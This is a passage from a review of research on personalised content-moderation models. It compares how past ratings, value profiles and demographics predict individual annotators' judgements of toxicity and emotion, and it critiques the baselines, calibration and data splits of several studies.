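The researchers tried four kinds of flow (MAF, NICE, RealNVP and CNF), which use different families of reversible functions. They compared these with a Gaussian mixture, a simpler model that adds several bell curves together. They ran each kind with the text alone and with three of the profiles described earlier: a one-hot identifier, HuBi-Formula and HuBi-Medium.

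The data came from three collections. Wikipedia Detox contains comments from discussions between Wikipedia editors, with about ten annotators per comment. It has toxicity ratings for 160,000 texts, and ratings of aggression and personal attacks for 100,000. The other two are Polish emotion datasets. Emotion Simple contains 100 opinions from websites, and Emotion Meanings contains 6,000 two-word phrases such as "colorful beads", rated by 16,101 people. In both, annotators gave ten ratings to each text they rated, covering eight emotions, emotional arousal, and how positive or negative the text felt. The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation, repeating each experiment on ten different divisions of the data and averaging the results.

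These are some of the held-out losses before tuning, where lower is better:

| Ratings predicted | Flow | Text only | One-hot | HuBi-Formula | HuBi-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | CNF | 0.123 | −0.071 | −0.120 | −0.138 |
| Aggression | CNF | 0.169 | 0.098 | 0.018 | −0.043 |
| Personal attack | CNF | 0.147 | 0.081 | −0.043 | −0.095 |
| Aggression and attack together | RealNVP | −3.348 | −3.618 | −3.024 | −1.721 |
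| Aggression and attack together | CNF | −3.511 | −2.734 | −3.700 | −2.136 |
| Emotion Simple | RealNVP | 2.558 | 1.785 | 2.373 | 1.436 |
| Emotion Simple | MAF | 1.913 | 2.640 | 2.639 | 1.931 |
| Emotion Meanings | RealNVP | −5.478 | −2.938 | −5.519 | −5.638 |

For toxicity, HuBi-Medium lowered the CNF model's loss from 0.123 to −0.138. With natural logarithms, the predicted probability density was typically about 30% higher at the rating the person actually gave. On Emotion Simple, the best personalised model (RealNVP with HuBi-Medium, with a loss of 1.436) beat the best text-only model (MAF, 1.913) by 0.48. The gain within RealNVP was larger, at 1.12, because its text-only version had a loss of 2.558.

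Profiles also made some models worse. When RealNVP predicted aggression and attack together, using HuBi-Medium instead of the text alone raised the loss from −3.348 to −1.721. In the full results, adding a profile lowered the loss in all 18 comparisons where a flow predicted a single rating, but in only 19 of 35 where it predicted two or ten at once. With the simpler Gaussian mixture, profiles always helped. The paper doesn't discuss this pattern. Flexible models that predict many ratings have more opportunity to learn coincidences, which would explain it, but the experiments didn't test this.

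The researchers then tuned the models' settings on Emotion Meanings and concluded that no variant showed a benefit from using text alone. Their MAF results contradict this, because the text-only model reached a loss of −11.54 and beat HuBi-Formula at −10.65, although the one-hot identifier and HuBi-Medium did better still. Tuning should lower the loss, but it raised the text-only model's loss in four of the five model types. With RealNVP, that loss rose from −5.48 to −2.35, which accounts for much of HuBi-Medium's large lead after tuning (−7.03 against −2.35).

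### Doubts about the flow results

The loss can be negative here, unlike the kind of penalty described above, because it uses the height of a curve. That height isn't a probability, so it can exceed 1. If all the probability lies evenly in an interval 0.1 wide, the curve has a height of 10 and the loss is −ln 10, or about −2.3.

Annotators could choose only a few fixed values, such as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. A flow can lower its loss without limit by putting ever narrower and taller spikes on these values, but this does not make it any better at predicting which value a person will choose. The usual precaution is to add random noise that spreads each rating evenly across the gap to the next one, but Miłkowski and colleagues do not describe doing this.

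The tuned results suggest that the researchers didn't use smoothing. Their sampling procedure implies that they rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. With smoothing, even a perfect predictor of all ten ratings could then get a loss no lower than about −14.3. The tuned MAF model with a one-hot identifier reached −14.08, which would mean that it predicted ten emotional reactions to a two-word phrase almost perfectly. Very narrow spikes in its predicted density are a more believable explanation.

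On aggression and attack together, HuBi-Medium also had a much worse loss than the text-only model. But when the researchers converted the curves into definite labels, the RealNVP model with HuBi-Medium had a macro F1 of 0.679, against 0.483 for text alone. Spikes could produce this result. Overconfidence could too, because a model that is right more often can still have a high loss if it is confident enough in its mistakes. In either case, whether the profile appears to help depends on the metric.

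It is also unclear how the researchers divided the data. They state that users and texts "were not mixed between sets", which seems to mean that nobody in the test data was also in the training data. In that case, one-hot identifiers and HuBi-Medium shouldn't help, because neither can serve unseen users without more training. Yet HuBi-Medium produced the lowest loss before tuning on every dataset except aggression and attack together. If the test annotators did appear in the training data, the gains are real but don't show whether personalisation helps with new users. Otherwise, the gains must have come from something other than personal information. The description of the split isn't detailed enough to tell which explanation is right.

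Emotion Simple makes this harder to understand. Its annotators supplied an average of 1.69 sets of ratings each, so holding one set out typically leaves one other set or none. The ten numbers in a set might reveal something about how strongly a person reacts in general. Even so, with HuBi-Medium, an ordinary non-flow model explained 58% of the variation, up from 39%, which is a large improvement from so little information.

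The most striking result came from a hybrid model, which gave an ordinary classifier the probabilities that a flow had produced for each text as extra input. On aggression and attack, this raised the text-only classifier's macro F1 from 0.587 to 0.869, higher than the 0.785 that HuBi-Medium achieved with a profile but without the extra input. However, the text-only flow had no information about the reader and had calculated its probabilities from the same text that the classifier already received. Extra processing can sometimes make existing information easier to use, but the flow's own labels had scored at most 0.519.

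A more likely explanation is that information about the test ratings leaked into the classifier's input. The researchers calculated the flow's probabilities for every text in the collection, including the texts they had trained it on. If a text in the classifier's test set had also been in the flow's training set, the extra input would have contained some information about the correct ratings. The paper doesn't mention a safeguard against this, so the hybrid scores are weak evidence that uncertainty information improves predictions.

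The study also couldn't measure how consistent people are, because nobody rated the same text more than once. Miłkowski and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a proper test would need several ratings from one person, perhaps a few days apart. A high loss for a particular annotator might therefore mean that the model had learned too little about them, or that they would have answered differently the next week.

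The experiments by Sorensen and colleagues avoid two of these problems. Their model predicted answers from a fixed set, so spikes couldn't lower its loss, and they tested it only on unseen raters. A person's past ratings lowered the loss in all four large datasets, including ones on toxicity and hate speech. This is better evidence that a profile can reduce uncertainty, although the flow study used a different kind of profile.

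### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When it gives a 90% chance that a reader will call a comment toxic, the reader should do so about 90% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers group predictions with similar confidence, measure the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that were correct, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The model that relied on tea and coffee would have an error of 0.40, because it was 90% confident and right half the time.

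Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that predicts a 50% chance that each reader will object to the "idiot" comment is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between Sofia and Tara.

A personal filter needs calibrated probabilities to decide when to hide a comment. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, gives the rule for a general moderation system. If C₁ is the penalty for removing a harmless comment and C₂ is the penalty for leaving a toxic one up, the system should remove a comment when the probability that it is toxic exceeds C₁ / (C₁ + C₂). A personal filter could use the same rule with the user's own values for C₁ and C₂. If Sofia minds seeing an insult three times as much as missing a harmless comment, her filter should hide any comment with a probability above 1 / (1 + 3) = 25%. If her model is overconfident, this threshold no longer reflects her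 wishes.

General models are often badly calibrated. Yadav tested an inexpensive commercial model on 142,658 comments from the Civil Comments data and compared its probabilities with the share of raters who had called each comment toxic. When the model gave a probability of 97%, only 49% of raters agreed on average. Its confidence was also unrelated to how much people disagreed, and it was often most confident about sarcastic or coded remarks that divided them. Perspective and other specialised classifiers did better in this respect. However, the commercial model's confidence was the most useful signal for deciding which comments to send to a human moderator when mistakes have serious consequences. Low confidence can therefore identify comments that are risky to decide automatically, without showing that readers disagree about them.

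Developers can often improve calibration without retraining. The most common method is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw output scores by one number, chosen so that the probabilities fit a separate set of ratings. Bisharat and colleagues adjusted the probabilities of existing models to match the spread of annotators' answers. On three datasets covering cyberbullying, abuse and irony, this captured most of the benefit of retraining. But in *Embracing Diversity* (2025), temperature scaling made calibration worse for models already trained on the spread of human labels.

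A well-calibrated general model is a harder baseline for a personalised model to beat than the overconfident models used in many comparisons, because some of the apparent gain from a profile may come from better calibration. But calibration can't replace a profile, because a model that gives one set of probabilities per comment can predict that readers will disagree, but not how a given reader will judge the comment. Bisharat and colleagues found that a model trained to predict the spread of answers about irony matched both men's and women's judgements better than one trained on majority labels, but the gap in performance between the two groups stayed the same.

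There is less research on the calibration of personalised models. Sorensen and colleagues found that, after training, their models were well calibrated for unseen raters. Without training on the task, versions of the language model adapted to follow instructions were more accurate than the unadapted version in five of six datasets. However, their loss was higher in four of the six because they were less well calibrated. A developer who pastes a profile into the prompt of an ordinary chatbot may therefore get good guesses with unreliable probabilities.

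The choice of examples in the prompt may also affect calibration. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), an entry in a competition on modelling disagreement, reports that choosing a person's past ratings to cover different labels seemed to help language models calibrate their predictions on rating scales, though its results weren't conclusive. With a separate output head for each annotator, the model in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* became appropriately uncertain about posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive, which improved its calibration on them but not its accuracy. This is still useful to a platform, which can ask the user or leave the post visible when the model is unsure.

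Personalisation simplifies one aspect of measuring calibration. Bisharat and colleagues cite the objection that expected calibration error makes little sense when people disagree, because it treats the majority label as correct. With a personalised model, evaluators can instead use each person's own rating as the reference.

Researchers have to pool ratings from many people to get enough data to measure calibration, so a model can appear well calibrated overall while being overconfident about Sofia and underconfident about Tara. Checking calibration for one person takes a lot of data, and many annotators in these datasets rated no more than 20 comments in total. If a model makes 20 predictions about Sofia at 90% confidence, about 18 should be correct. If its true accuracy were 80%, about 16 would be correct, and chance alone often produces a difference of two.

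Averages can also hide who benefits. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several kinds of model that predict individual annotators' ratings, using a large collection of datasets. The models generally did better for annotators who tended to agree with others, and more ratings from an annotator didn't significantly improve performance. A low average loss is therefore least reliable as a guide for people whose views depart most from the majority, who also have the most to gain from a personal prediction.

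## Which information about a person helps

A platform could ask new users about their age and politics, have them rate a few comments, or let them describe what content bothers them. To compare these options fairly, a study must use the same model, texts and readers for each.

### Usable information

Sorensen and colleagues compare profiles by their usable information, which is how far a profile lowers held-out loss:

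Iᵥ(P → Y | X) = Hᵥ(Y | X) − Hᵥ(Y | X, P)

As before, Y is the rating, X is the text and P is the profile. V is a family of models, such as every version of a language model that training could produce. Hᵥ(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any model in V can reach from the text alone, and Hᵥ(Y | X, P) is the lowest from the text and the profile together.

The definition refers to a family of models because a profile can contain information that a model can't use. An encrypted copy of Sofia's rating history contains everything in the original, but it has no usable information for a model that can't decrypt it.

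Researchers estimate usable information by training one copy of a model with the profile and another without it, testing both on the same new ratings, and subtracting the first copy's loss from the second's. The estimate can be negative, even though the true value can't, because the copy trained with the profile may learn coincidences from it.

### Past ratings, value profiles and demographics

Sorensen and colleagues ran this comparison on six datasets, using Gemma 2 9B, a small Google language model, to make the predictions. They ran it five times, each time holding back a different half of the raters for testing. They also split each person's ratings at random, using some for the profile and leaving the rest for the model to predict.

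The table gives the losses in nats for the four large datasets. The hate speech ratings come from 864 people in the Kumar data. DICES contains 160 people's toxicity ratings of chatbot conversations, and OpinionQA contains about 10,000 Americans' answers to an opinion survey. ValuePrism is a collection of moral judgements.

| Profile | Hate speech | Toxicity (DICES) | Political opinions (OpinionQA) | Moral judgements (ValuePrism) |
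|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.569 | 0.668 | 0.987 | 0.852 |
| All demographic answers | 0.565 | 0.667 | 0.859 | Not available |
| One past rating | 0.553 | 0.644 | 0.964 | 0.738 |
| Up to 8 past ratings | 0.500 | 0.580 | 0.870 | 0.591 |
| Up to 32 past ratings (16 for DICES) | 0.489 | 0.563 | 0.829 | 0.547 |
| Value profile written by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.509 | 0.594 | 0.870 | 0.566 |

Past ratings helped most on all four datasets. For hate speech, they lowered the loss by 0.079 nats, so the probability the model gave to a person's actual answer typically rose from about 57% to 61%. Accuracy rose from 70.5% to 76.3%. Past ratings also lowered the loss on the two smaller datasets, which cover British political opinions and preferences between chatbot answers, but those results are too noisy to rank the profiles.

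Value profiles came second on hate speech and toxicity. Gemini wrote them from the same past ratings, so the researchers could calculate how much of the ratings' usable information the profiles kept. They kept 76% for hate speech, 71% for toxicity and 74% for political opinions. They kept 94% on ValuePrism, but each "rater" in that dataset is a single value, right or duty, which is easier to capture in a written description than a person is.

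The quality of the summary depends on the model that writes it. Gemma 2 27B wrote the toxicity profiles described earlier that made predictions worse, and profiles by the even smaller Gemma 2 9B also gave a higher loss than no profile (0.683). The two models' profiles helped on the other large datasets, but for hate speech they kept only 18% and 33% of the information in the ratings.

Demographic answers added almost nothing to predictions about hate speech or toxicity. The 18 answers used for hate speech went well beyond age and gender, including whether the person had been a target of toxic content and whether they considered toxic comments a problem. All 18 together were less useful than one past rating.

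Political opinions were the exception. A person's stated ideology alone lowered the loss from 0.987 to 0.896, unsurprisingly, since ideology is closely related to answers on a political survey. All the demographic answers together did slightly better than a value profile, and combining the two lowered the loss to 0.829, the same as 32 past ratings. For hate speech, adding demographics to the value profile made no difference.

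### Why group differences predict so little

A clear difference between groups can still be little help in predicting an individual rating. The weak result for demographics is therefore compatible with the survey by Kumar and colleagues, in which people who considered religion very important had 1.84 times the odds of flagging a comment.

Suppose that half of all readers are very religious and half are not religious, and that the non-religious half flag 29% of comments. The religious half, whose odds of flagging are 1.84 times as high, flag about 43%. Without information about a reader's group, a model's best prediction is a 36% chance of flagging for everyone, which gives an average loss of 0.653 nats. With that information, the loss is 0.602 nats for the non-religious half and 0.683 for the religious half, or 0.643 on average. Including whether someone is religious therefore reduces the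 loss by about 0.01 nats, roughly an eighth of the reduction from past ratings.

Sorensen and colleagues measured 0.010 nats for the same question. The close match is partly luck, because people in their sample flagged a different share of comments. Religion was the most informative of the 18 answers, and the model did slightly better with it alone (0.558) than with all 18 (0.565), although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The other 17 answers may mostly have given the model more chance patterns to learn.

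A more capable model might find subtler patterns in demographic answers than Gemma 2 did, but it still couldn't tell Tara from Sofia.

### Grouping readers by how they rate

A platform could also sort readers by their judgements instead of their demographics. Sorensen and colleagues tested this by replacing individual value profiles with a few shared ones:

1. Take 100 value profiles at random as candidates.
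2. Calculate how well each candidate predicts each training rater's past ratings.
3. Search for the two, four or eight candidates that give the lowest total loss when every rater is assigned to the best one for them.
4. Assign each new person to the candidate that best predicts the ratings they have already supplied.

On DICES, two shared profiles kept 60% of the information in people's past ratings. One began with "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior" and the other with "Strong reaction to overt negativity or hate speech". Much of the difference between these raters was therefore in how easily they called something toxic, which HuBi-Formula stores as a single number. Grouping people by country, the most informative demographic question in this dataset, did worse than the two profiles, with a loss of 0.666 compared with 0.605.

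Four shared profiles kept 88%, compared with 71% for individual profiles. The result is plausible because the grouping method checks candidate profiles against a person's real ratings and keeps the best fit, whereas Gemini writes each individual profile without this check. A system could write several profiles for each user and test them the same way.

The people in the hate speech data were harder to divide into types, and they differed in more specific ways, such as how they felt about profanity or stereotypes. Two shared profiles gave a loss of 0.572, slightly worse than no profile, while four kept 37% of the information and eight kept 46%. The paper's main text gives the share as 20% or more for this dataset, but its appendix shows that this is true only with four or more groups.

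*Beyond Majority Voting* reports a similar benefit from grouping annotators who tend to agree. Its group models predicted better than majority-vote models and models of individual annotators. Group models have more ratings to learn from than individual models do, which may explain why they did better.

### Known annotators and new users

Many studies test a model on new texts rated by the same annotators as the training texts. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) examined how much this choice matters. They combined five datasets in which Americans judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. Together the datasets contain 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 annotators.

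The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta, on four kinds of input: the text alone; the text with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education); the text with an identification number; and the text with both. They repeated each main experiment 30 times with different random seeds, so small differences in results between the inputs are unlikely to come from random variation in training.

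They also split the data by text and by annotator. The first split tested the model on new texts, though it had learned from other ratings by the same people. The second tested it on new annotators.

| Added to the text | New texts, known annotators | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Small gain | Negligible gain |
| Identification number | Large gain | Negligible gain |
| Both | About the same as the number alone | Negligible gain |

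Identification numbers were bound to fail with new annotators, but demographics could have helped. If the model had learned how older women, for example, tend to judge offensiveness, it could have used that to predict the judgments of an older woman it had no ratings from. It apparently hadn't learned this, so the researchers looked for another explanation of the small gain with known annotators.

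Some combinations of demographic answers match only one annotator. In the intimacy data, 16 annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a non-binary white person aged 40 to 44 with a degree. That description identifies the person as well as a name would, so the model can learn how this individual rates texts and use that pattern whenever the description appears.

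Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators who had unique combinations of demographic traits with annotators who had the most common ones. Demographics improved predictions most for the people with unique combinations, and did not consistently or substantially improve them for the others. If demographics were really linked to judgement, they should have improved predictions for both groups.

The researchers also consider the explanation that people with rare combinations may have had experiences that shape their judgements more strongly. The comparison can't rule this out, but the whole pattern, including the failure with new annotators, is easier to explain if the model used rare combinations as identifiers.

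For a platform, this kind of mistake could be worse than having no profile. Suppose Tara is the only 34-year-old woman with a degree in the training data, and she tolerates insults. The model treats her tolerance as typical of everyone with that description. When Sofia signs up with the same description, the model shows her the insults she wanted to avoid. The model would still have looked successful in a test on new comments that Tara had rated.

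The study was limited to annotators from the United States and to profiles with only four attributes, which left out, for instance, religion and political views. A smaller experiment with another model, Mistral 7B, gave the same pattern for known annotators on two of the five tasks.

### Two studies of the same data

Two earlier studies found that demographics help, but their results on identifiers conflicted. Both used the Kumar data and measured mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted rating and the person's actual rating on a scale from 0 to 4.

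*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) introduces a system in which a developer chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws annotators who fit that description, predicts how each would rate a comment, and combines the predictions into a verdict. To predict individual ratings, it joins a language model to a recommender system that learns a vector for each annotator and each group they belong to.

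Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, put a written description of the annotator before the comment in the model's input. It gave the person's demographics and summarised their survey answers about life online, such as which media they used and whether they thought toxic comments were a problem.

| Information given to the model | Error in *Jury Learning* | Error in *When the Majority is Wrong* |
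|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Text and identifier | Not reported | 0.92 |
| Text and demographics | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Text, demographics and identifier | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Text, demographics and survey answers | Not reported | 0.69 |
| All of these | Not reported | 0.74 |

In *Jury Learning*, the identifier brought the largest improvement and narrowed the differences in error between groups. The text-only model had an error of 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, while the full model had errors of 0.65 and 0.62. In the later study, however, adding an identifier made predictions worse in every comparison.

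The most likely reason is that the models received the identifier in different forms. Gordon and colleagues gave each annotator a vector that training could adjust, whereas Fleisig and colleagues put the identifier into the text. Fleisig's team suggests that their language model makes good use of descriptions in words but poor use of labels with no meaning of their own. A shortage of ratings can't be the whole explanation, because both teams had only about 20 per person, but it may have contributed. Orlikowski and colleagues also put identifiers into the text, with good results, but their model was about 65 times as large and they had at least 40 ratings per annotator on average.

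Fleisig and colleagues also used unusual identifiers. Their copy of the data didn't show which ratings came from the same person, so they assigned one identifier to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one annotator, so the identifier and the full set of answers picked out almost exactly the same people. Yet the error was 0.92 with the identifier and 0.69 with the answers. This comparison shows which format suited the model, but it can't show that knowing someone's identity is less useful than knowing their background.

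The annotators' demographic and survey answers may also have worked as identifiers. Fleisig and colleagues divided the data by comment, so their model had usually trained on other ratings by the annotators in the test. Sorensen and colleagues gave their model the same kinds of answers, also from the Kumar data, but tested it on unseen users, and the gain nearly vanished. We would expect this if the answers had mostly helped the earlier model to recognise individuals. But Sorensen and colleagues trained on only about 430 people, so their model may also have missed real patterns that a larger sample would have revealed.

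Small differences in the later study may be due to chance. When Fleisig and colleagues gave the model the text and only the annotator's gender, the error rose to 1.0, compared with 0.88 for the text alone. A model can give an unhelpful attribute no weight, so an increase this large suggests that the results varied a good deal between training runs. Such variation could also explain the difference between 0.88 without an identifier and 0.92 with one, but it is less likely to explain the fall to 0.69.

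Some questions were still more useful than others. A model given only race, social media use and the person's opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem had an error of 0.79, the same as with the full set of demographics. A platform that does use a questionnaire may be able to keep it short.

### Sarcasm, irony and other tasks

A 2025 competition let several teams compare profiles on the same data. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its four tasks: recognising sarcasm, recognising irony, recognising paraphrases, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Teams could try to predict the spread of annotators' answers, each annotator's own answer, or both.

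The winning team trained a language model on the task and filled its prompt with as many of the annotator's past ratings as would fit. When the team removed parts of the system to see what mattered, past ratings accounted for large gains and demographics for almost none. This confirmation of the earlier results isn't fully independent, because Sorensen was also on the winning team. The runner-up system, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came from a different group and also relied on past ratings, with ten examples per annotator.

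The competition also produced some evidence that demographics help. A team using RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, found that nationality and ethnicity improved its predictions. But the competition didn't test new annotators, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge. Every annotator in the test data was also in the training data, so these attributes could have helped the model recognise individual annotators.

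Predicting individual annotators' answers was difficult even under these favourable conditions. On the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, only the winning team did significantly better than a baseline that always gave the most common answer. The winner was wrong 28.9% of the time and the baseline 31.6%.

### Emotional reactions to news

Richer questionnaires may be more useful for predicting emotions. For *iNews*, Hu and Collier (2025) asked 291 people in the United Kingdom how they felt about Facebook posts from British news outlets. Each person saw about 50 of the 2,899 posts and rated several aspects of their reaction, including arousal (how strongly the post affected them), on a scale from 1 to 7. They also answered questions about their politics, trust in the media, personality, mood and usual emotional reactions.

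The researchers first measured how much of the variation in arousal each kind of information could explain. The post alone explained 13.1%, and 47 questionnaire facts about the person alone explained 15.2%. Combined, they explained 28.6%. The post and the person's identity together explained 31.7%, so the questionnaire seems to have captured most of the lasting differences between these people.

That conclusion is somewhat too favourable, because the analysis fitted 47 variables to only 291 people and measured the fit on the same people. Even 47 irrelevant variables would have explained roughly 3% of the variation by chance, but the rest of the explained variation is still substantial. The questions were directly about emotional reactions, which may explain why they were more informative than age or gender usually is.

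Predicting the rating of a particular person was harder. Hu and Collier gave seven language models a description of each post, with and without the questionnaire answers, and tested them on 579 ratings by 30 people. The models had no special training for the task. These are the shares of ratings that some of them predicted exactly:

| Model | Post only | Post and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.4% | 36.4% |
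| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.4% | 27.5% |

Most models given a description of the post did better with questionnaire answers, but GPT-4o did worse. When the models were given a screenshot instead, the answers helped GPT-4o slightly and made another model slightly worse. Whether a questionnaire helps an untrained model therefore depends on the model and on how it receives the post.

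Past ratings helped more. With 32 of a person's earlier ratings and no questionnaire, Gemini predicted 42.1% of the ratings exactly. Adding the questionnaire raised this to 44.4%, which Hu and Collier take as a sign that the two sources contain different information. They may be right, but the improvement is about 13 of the 579 ratings and could be due to chance.

### What a new user has to supply

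A new user has no rating history, but the unseen raters in the experiments by Sorensen and colleagues had supplied some ratings for their profiles. The results therefore apply to a new user who has completed a short rating exercise, but not to one who has given the platform no information.

The exercise might not need to be long. One past rating provided about a fifth of the largest gain on hate speech and a quarter on toxicity. Up to eight ratings provided 87% and 85%. These last figures may understate the value of additional ratings, because some people had eight or fewer to put in their profiles.

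A model that has not been trained on other people's histories may need more examples before its accuracy improves. In the news experiment, Gemini's accuracy fell when it received four past ratings. It exceeded its starting accuracy only with eight ratings, or with 16 when it also received the questionnaire. The model from Sorensen and colleagues, which was trained on other people's histories, improved from the first rating.

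New users also bring new comments, which makes prediction harder. The raters in DICES shared a pool of 990 conversations, so the model had already learned from other people's ratings of the test conversations. The hate speech data are closer to those of a live platform, with about 19,000 comments and roughly two ratings each.

A written description is the other way to begin without a rating history. The value profiles in these experiments came from past ratings, so the results don't show how well a user's own description would work. Users might mention things that a few ratings can't reveal, such as Tara's dislike of remarks about people's bodies. They might also describe the reader they would like to be and then react differently to real comments.

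## How much of the gain is really personal

A personalised model can outperform a general one even if it has learned nothing about individuals. The general model may have been poorly tuned, or the profiles may have shifted every user's predictions in the same direction. In both cases, a better general model would bring the same improvement without personal data.

### Telling personal gains from general ones

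Suppose a general filter correctly ranks 100 comments from most to least insulting and hides the worst 60. Tara wants only the worst 10 hidden and Sofia the worst 30, so the filter wrongly hides 50 comments for Tara and 30 for Sofia.

| Filter | Hidden for Tara | Hidden for Sofia | Accuracy for Tara | Accuracy for Sofia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, badly adjusted | 60 | 60 | 50% | 70% | 60% |
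| General, well adjusted | 20 | 20 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Personalised | 10 | 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Personalised, with profiles swapped | 30 | 10 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The personalised filter beats the badly adjusted one by 40 percentage points. But hiding 20 comments for everyone already accounts for 30 of those points, so the profiles add only 10. To measure the personal gain, researchers need to compare the personalised model with a general model tuned just as carefully. Sorensen and colleagues used such a baseline and found a gain of about six percentage points in accuracy on hate speech.

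Researchers can also shuffle the profiles so that each user gets someone else's. If a stranger's profile works just as well, the gain isn't personal. In the example, swapping the two profiles lowers accuracy from 100% to 80%. That is still better than the badly adjusted filter, so if that filter were a study's only baseline, even the wrong profiles would look like a success.

Finally, because averages can hide who benefits, a study should report how many people gained and how many lost.

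### What the 86% measures

The 86% improvement that Kumar and colleagues reported comes from adjusting one number per person, the threshold applied to Perspective's scores. They left the scores themselves unchanged, tried different thresholds for each participant, and kept the one with the highest F1 score for identifying comments the participant didn't want to see.

The best single threshold for everyone was any value between 0.18 and 0.49, which gave a precision of 0.35 and an accuracy of 0.37. Personal thresholds raised average precision to 0.60 and average accuracy to 0.68. The 86% increase in accuracy is relative and equals 31 percentage points. Accuracy improved for 71.5% of participants, so more than a quarter saw no improvement.

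An accuracy of 0.37 is worse than tossing a coin. The F1 score for unwanted comments doesn't count harmless comments correctly left visible, so a filter that hides nearly everything can still score well. At a threshold of 0.18, the filter would hide about 90 of every 100 comments in this sample. A precision of 0.35 means that participants didn't want to see about 32 of those 90. For an accuracy of 0.37, the filter must also be right about five or six of the ten comments it leaves visible. Participants therefore wanted to hide about 36 comments in 100, and a filter that hid nothing would have been right about 64% of the time. The same calculation for a threshold of 0.49 gives 57%. Measured against hiding nothing, personal thresholds improved accuracy by between 4 and 11 percentage points rather than 31.

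This comparison is a little unfair to the personal thresholds, because Kumar and colleagues didn't choose them for accuracy either. But another result in the same paper also suggests the baseline was weak. With a fixed threshold of 0.75, Perspective's toxicity label matched the median participant's for roughly 72% of the sample. That test used toxicity ratings rather than whether people wanted to see a comment, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

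The 0.68 may also be too high. Each participant rated only 20 comments, and the paper mentions no held-out ratings, so the researchers seem to have chosen and tested each threshold on the same answers. If a participant rated all 20 comments by tossing a coin, the best-fitting threshold would get about 66% of those answers right on average, but only 50% of new ones. The exact effect would differ here because the researchers maximised F1, not accuracy. The single threshold for everyone hardly has this problem, since one number can't fit chance patterns in hundreds of thousands of ratings.

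For 21.6% of participants, the best threshold was 0, which hides every comment. Participants who had wanted to see everything got a threshold of 1. At either extreme, a comment's text has no effect on whether it is hidden, so the threshold reflects only how strict the person was overall. This strictness is personal information, but nobody would use a filter that hides everything.

Thresholds for whole demographic groups helped much less than personal ones. Separate thresholds by age group gave the best accuracy, 0.44, while separate thresholds by race gave 0.36, slightly below the baseline. The groups are large enough that a threshold rarely fits one well by chance. The gap between 0.44 and the 0.68 reached with personal thresholds therefore combines real differences between people of the same age with whatever the personal thresholds gained by chance, and only held-out ratings could separate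 the two.

### The PRISM moderation system

*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* reports a large gain for PRISM, the system that keeps a threshold for each category of harm. The paper tested three filters, all using GPT-4.1-mini, on 1,702 ratings by 100 annotators selected from Measuring Hate Speech. The universal filter applied the average of the 100 profiles to everyone. The single-agent filter used each person's own profile and decided in one step. The full multi-agent system used the same individual profiles but divided the analysis among several expert roles.

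| Filter | Macro F1 | Precision | Recall | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 61.8% | 74.7% | 69.8% | 0.33 |
| Single agent, own profile | 74.5% | 78.9% | 79.4% | 0.58 |
| Multi-agent, own profile | 81.5% | 85.2% | 83.5% | 0.64 |

The headline improvement of 31.9% compares the first and last rows, so it combines the effects of two changes. Adding the profile raised macro F1 by 12.7 points, and dividing the work between agents raised it by another 7.0. The agents may have made better use of the profile, or they may have been better at judging comments regardless of the profile. The researchers didn't test a multi-agent system with the average profile, which would have shown which explanation was right.

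Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports that Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), improved by 49.5%, from 0.33 to 0.64, but that rise is about 94%. The published counts of right and wrong decisions confirm the 0.64, so either the 0.33 or the percentage is wrong. If the single-agent results cover the same 1,702 ratings, their precision, recall and kappa imply a macro F1 of about 79%, not the reported 74.5%. The profile would then have contributed more than the paper reports, and the extra agents less.

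The universal filter was probably a weak baseline. The researchers chose about 20 annotators from each of five bands, from very strict to very lenient. This gave people with unusual standards more weight than they would have in an ordinary sample, and an average profile suits them badly. In a separate experiment, both personalised filters beat the universal one after only two ratings from each user. The researchers conclude that the average profile is much worse than the system's default profile adjusted with a little feedback. The default profile uses the population's median thresholds, so it could also have served as a general baseline. Its score without feedback would show how much of the gain needed personal data.

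The main test may also have included ratings the system had already used. The 1,702 test items come to 17 per annotator, roughly everything these people had rated, and the paper describes no held-out set for this test. The experiment with two or more ratings did use held-out items, so it is better evidence that the profiles work on new comments, but it kept the same universal baseline.

Even with these advantages, the multi-agent system hid far too many harmless comments. It caught 750 of the 752 comments that the annotators considered hateful, but it also hid 311 of the 950 they considered harmless. In this sample, 44% of the ratings were "hateful". If a user objected to only 50 of every 1,000 comments and the error rates stayed the same, the filter would hide those 50 along with about 311 harmless ones. The system might hide a smaller share of harmless comments on a real platform, where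 many of them are easy to recognise.

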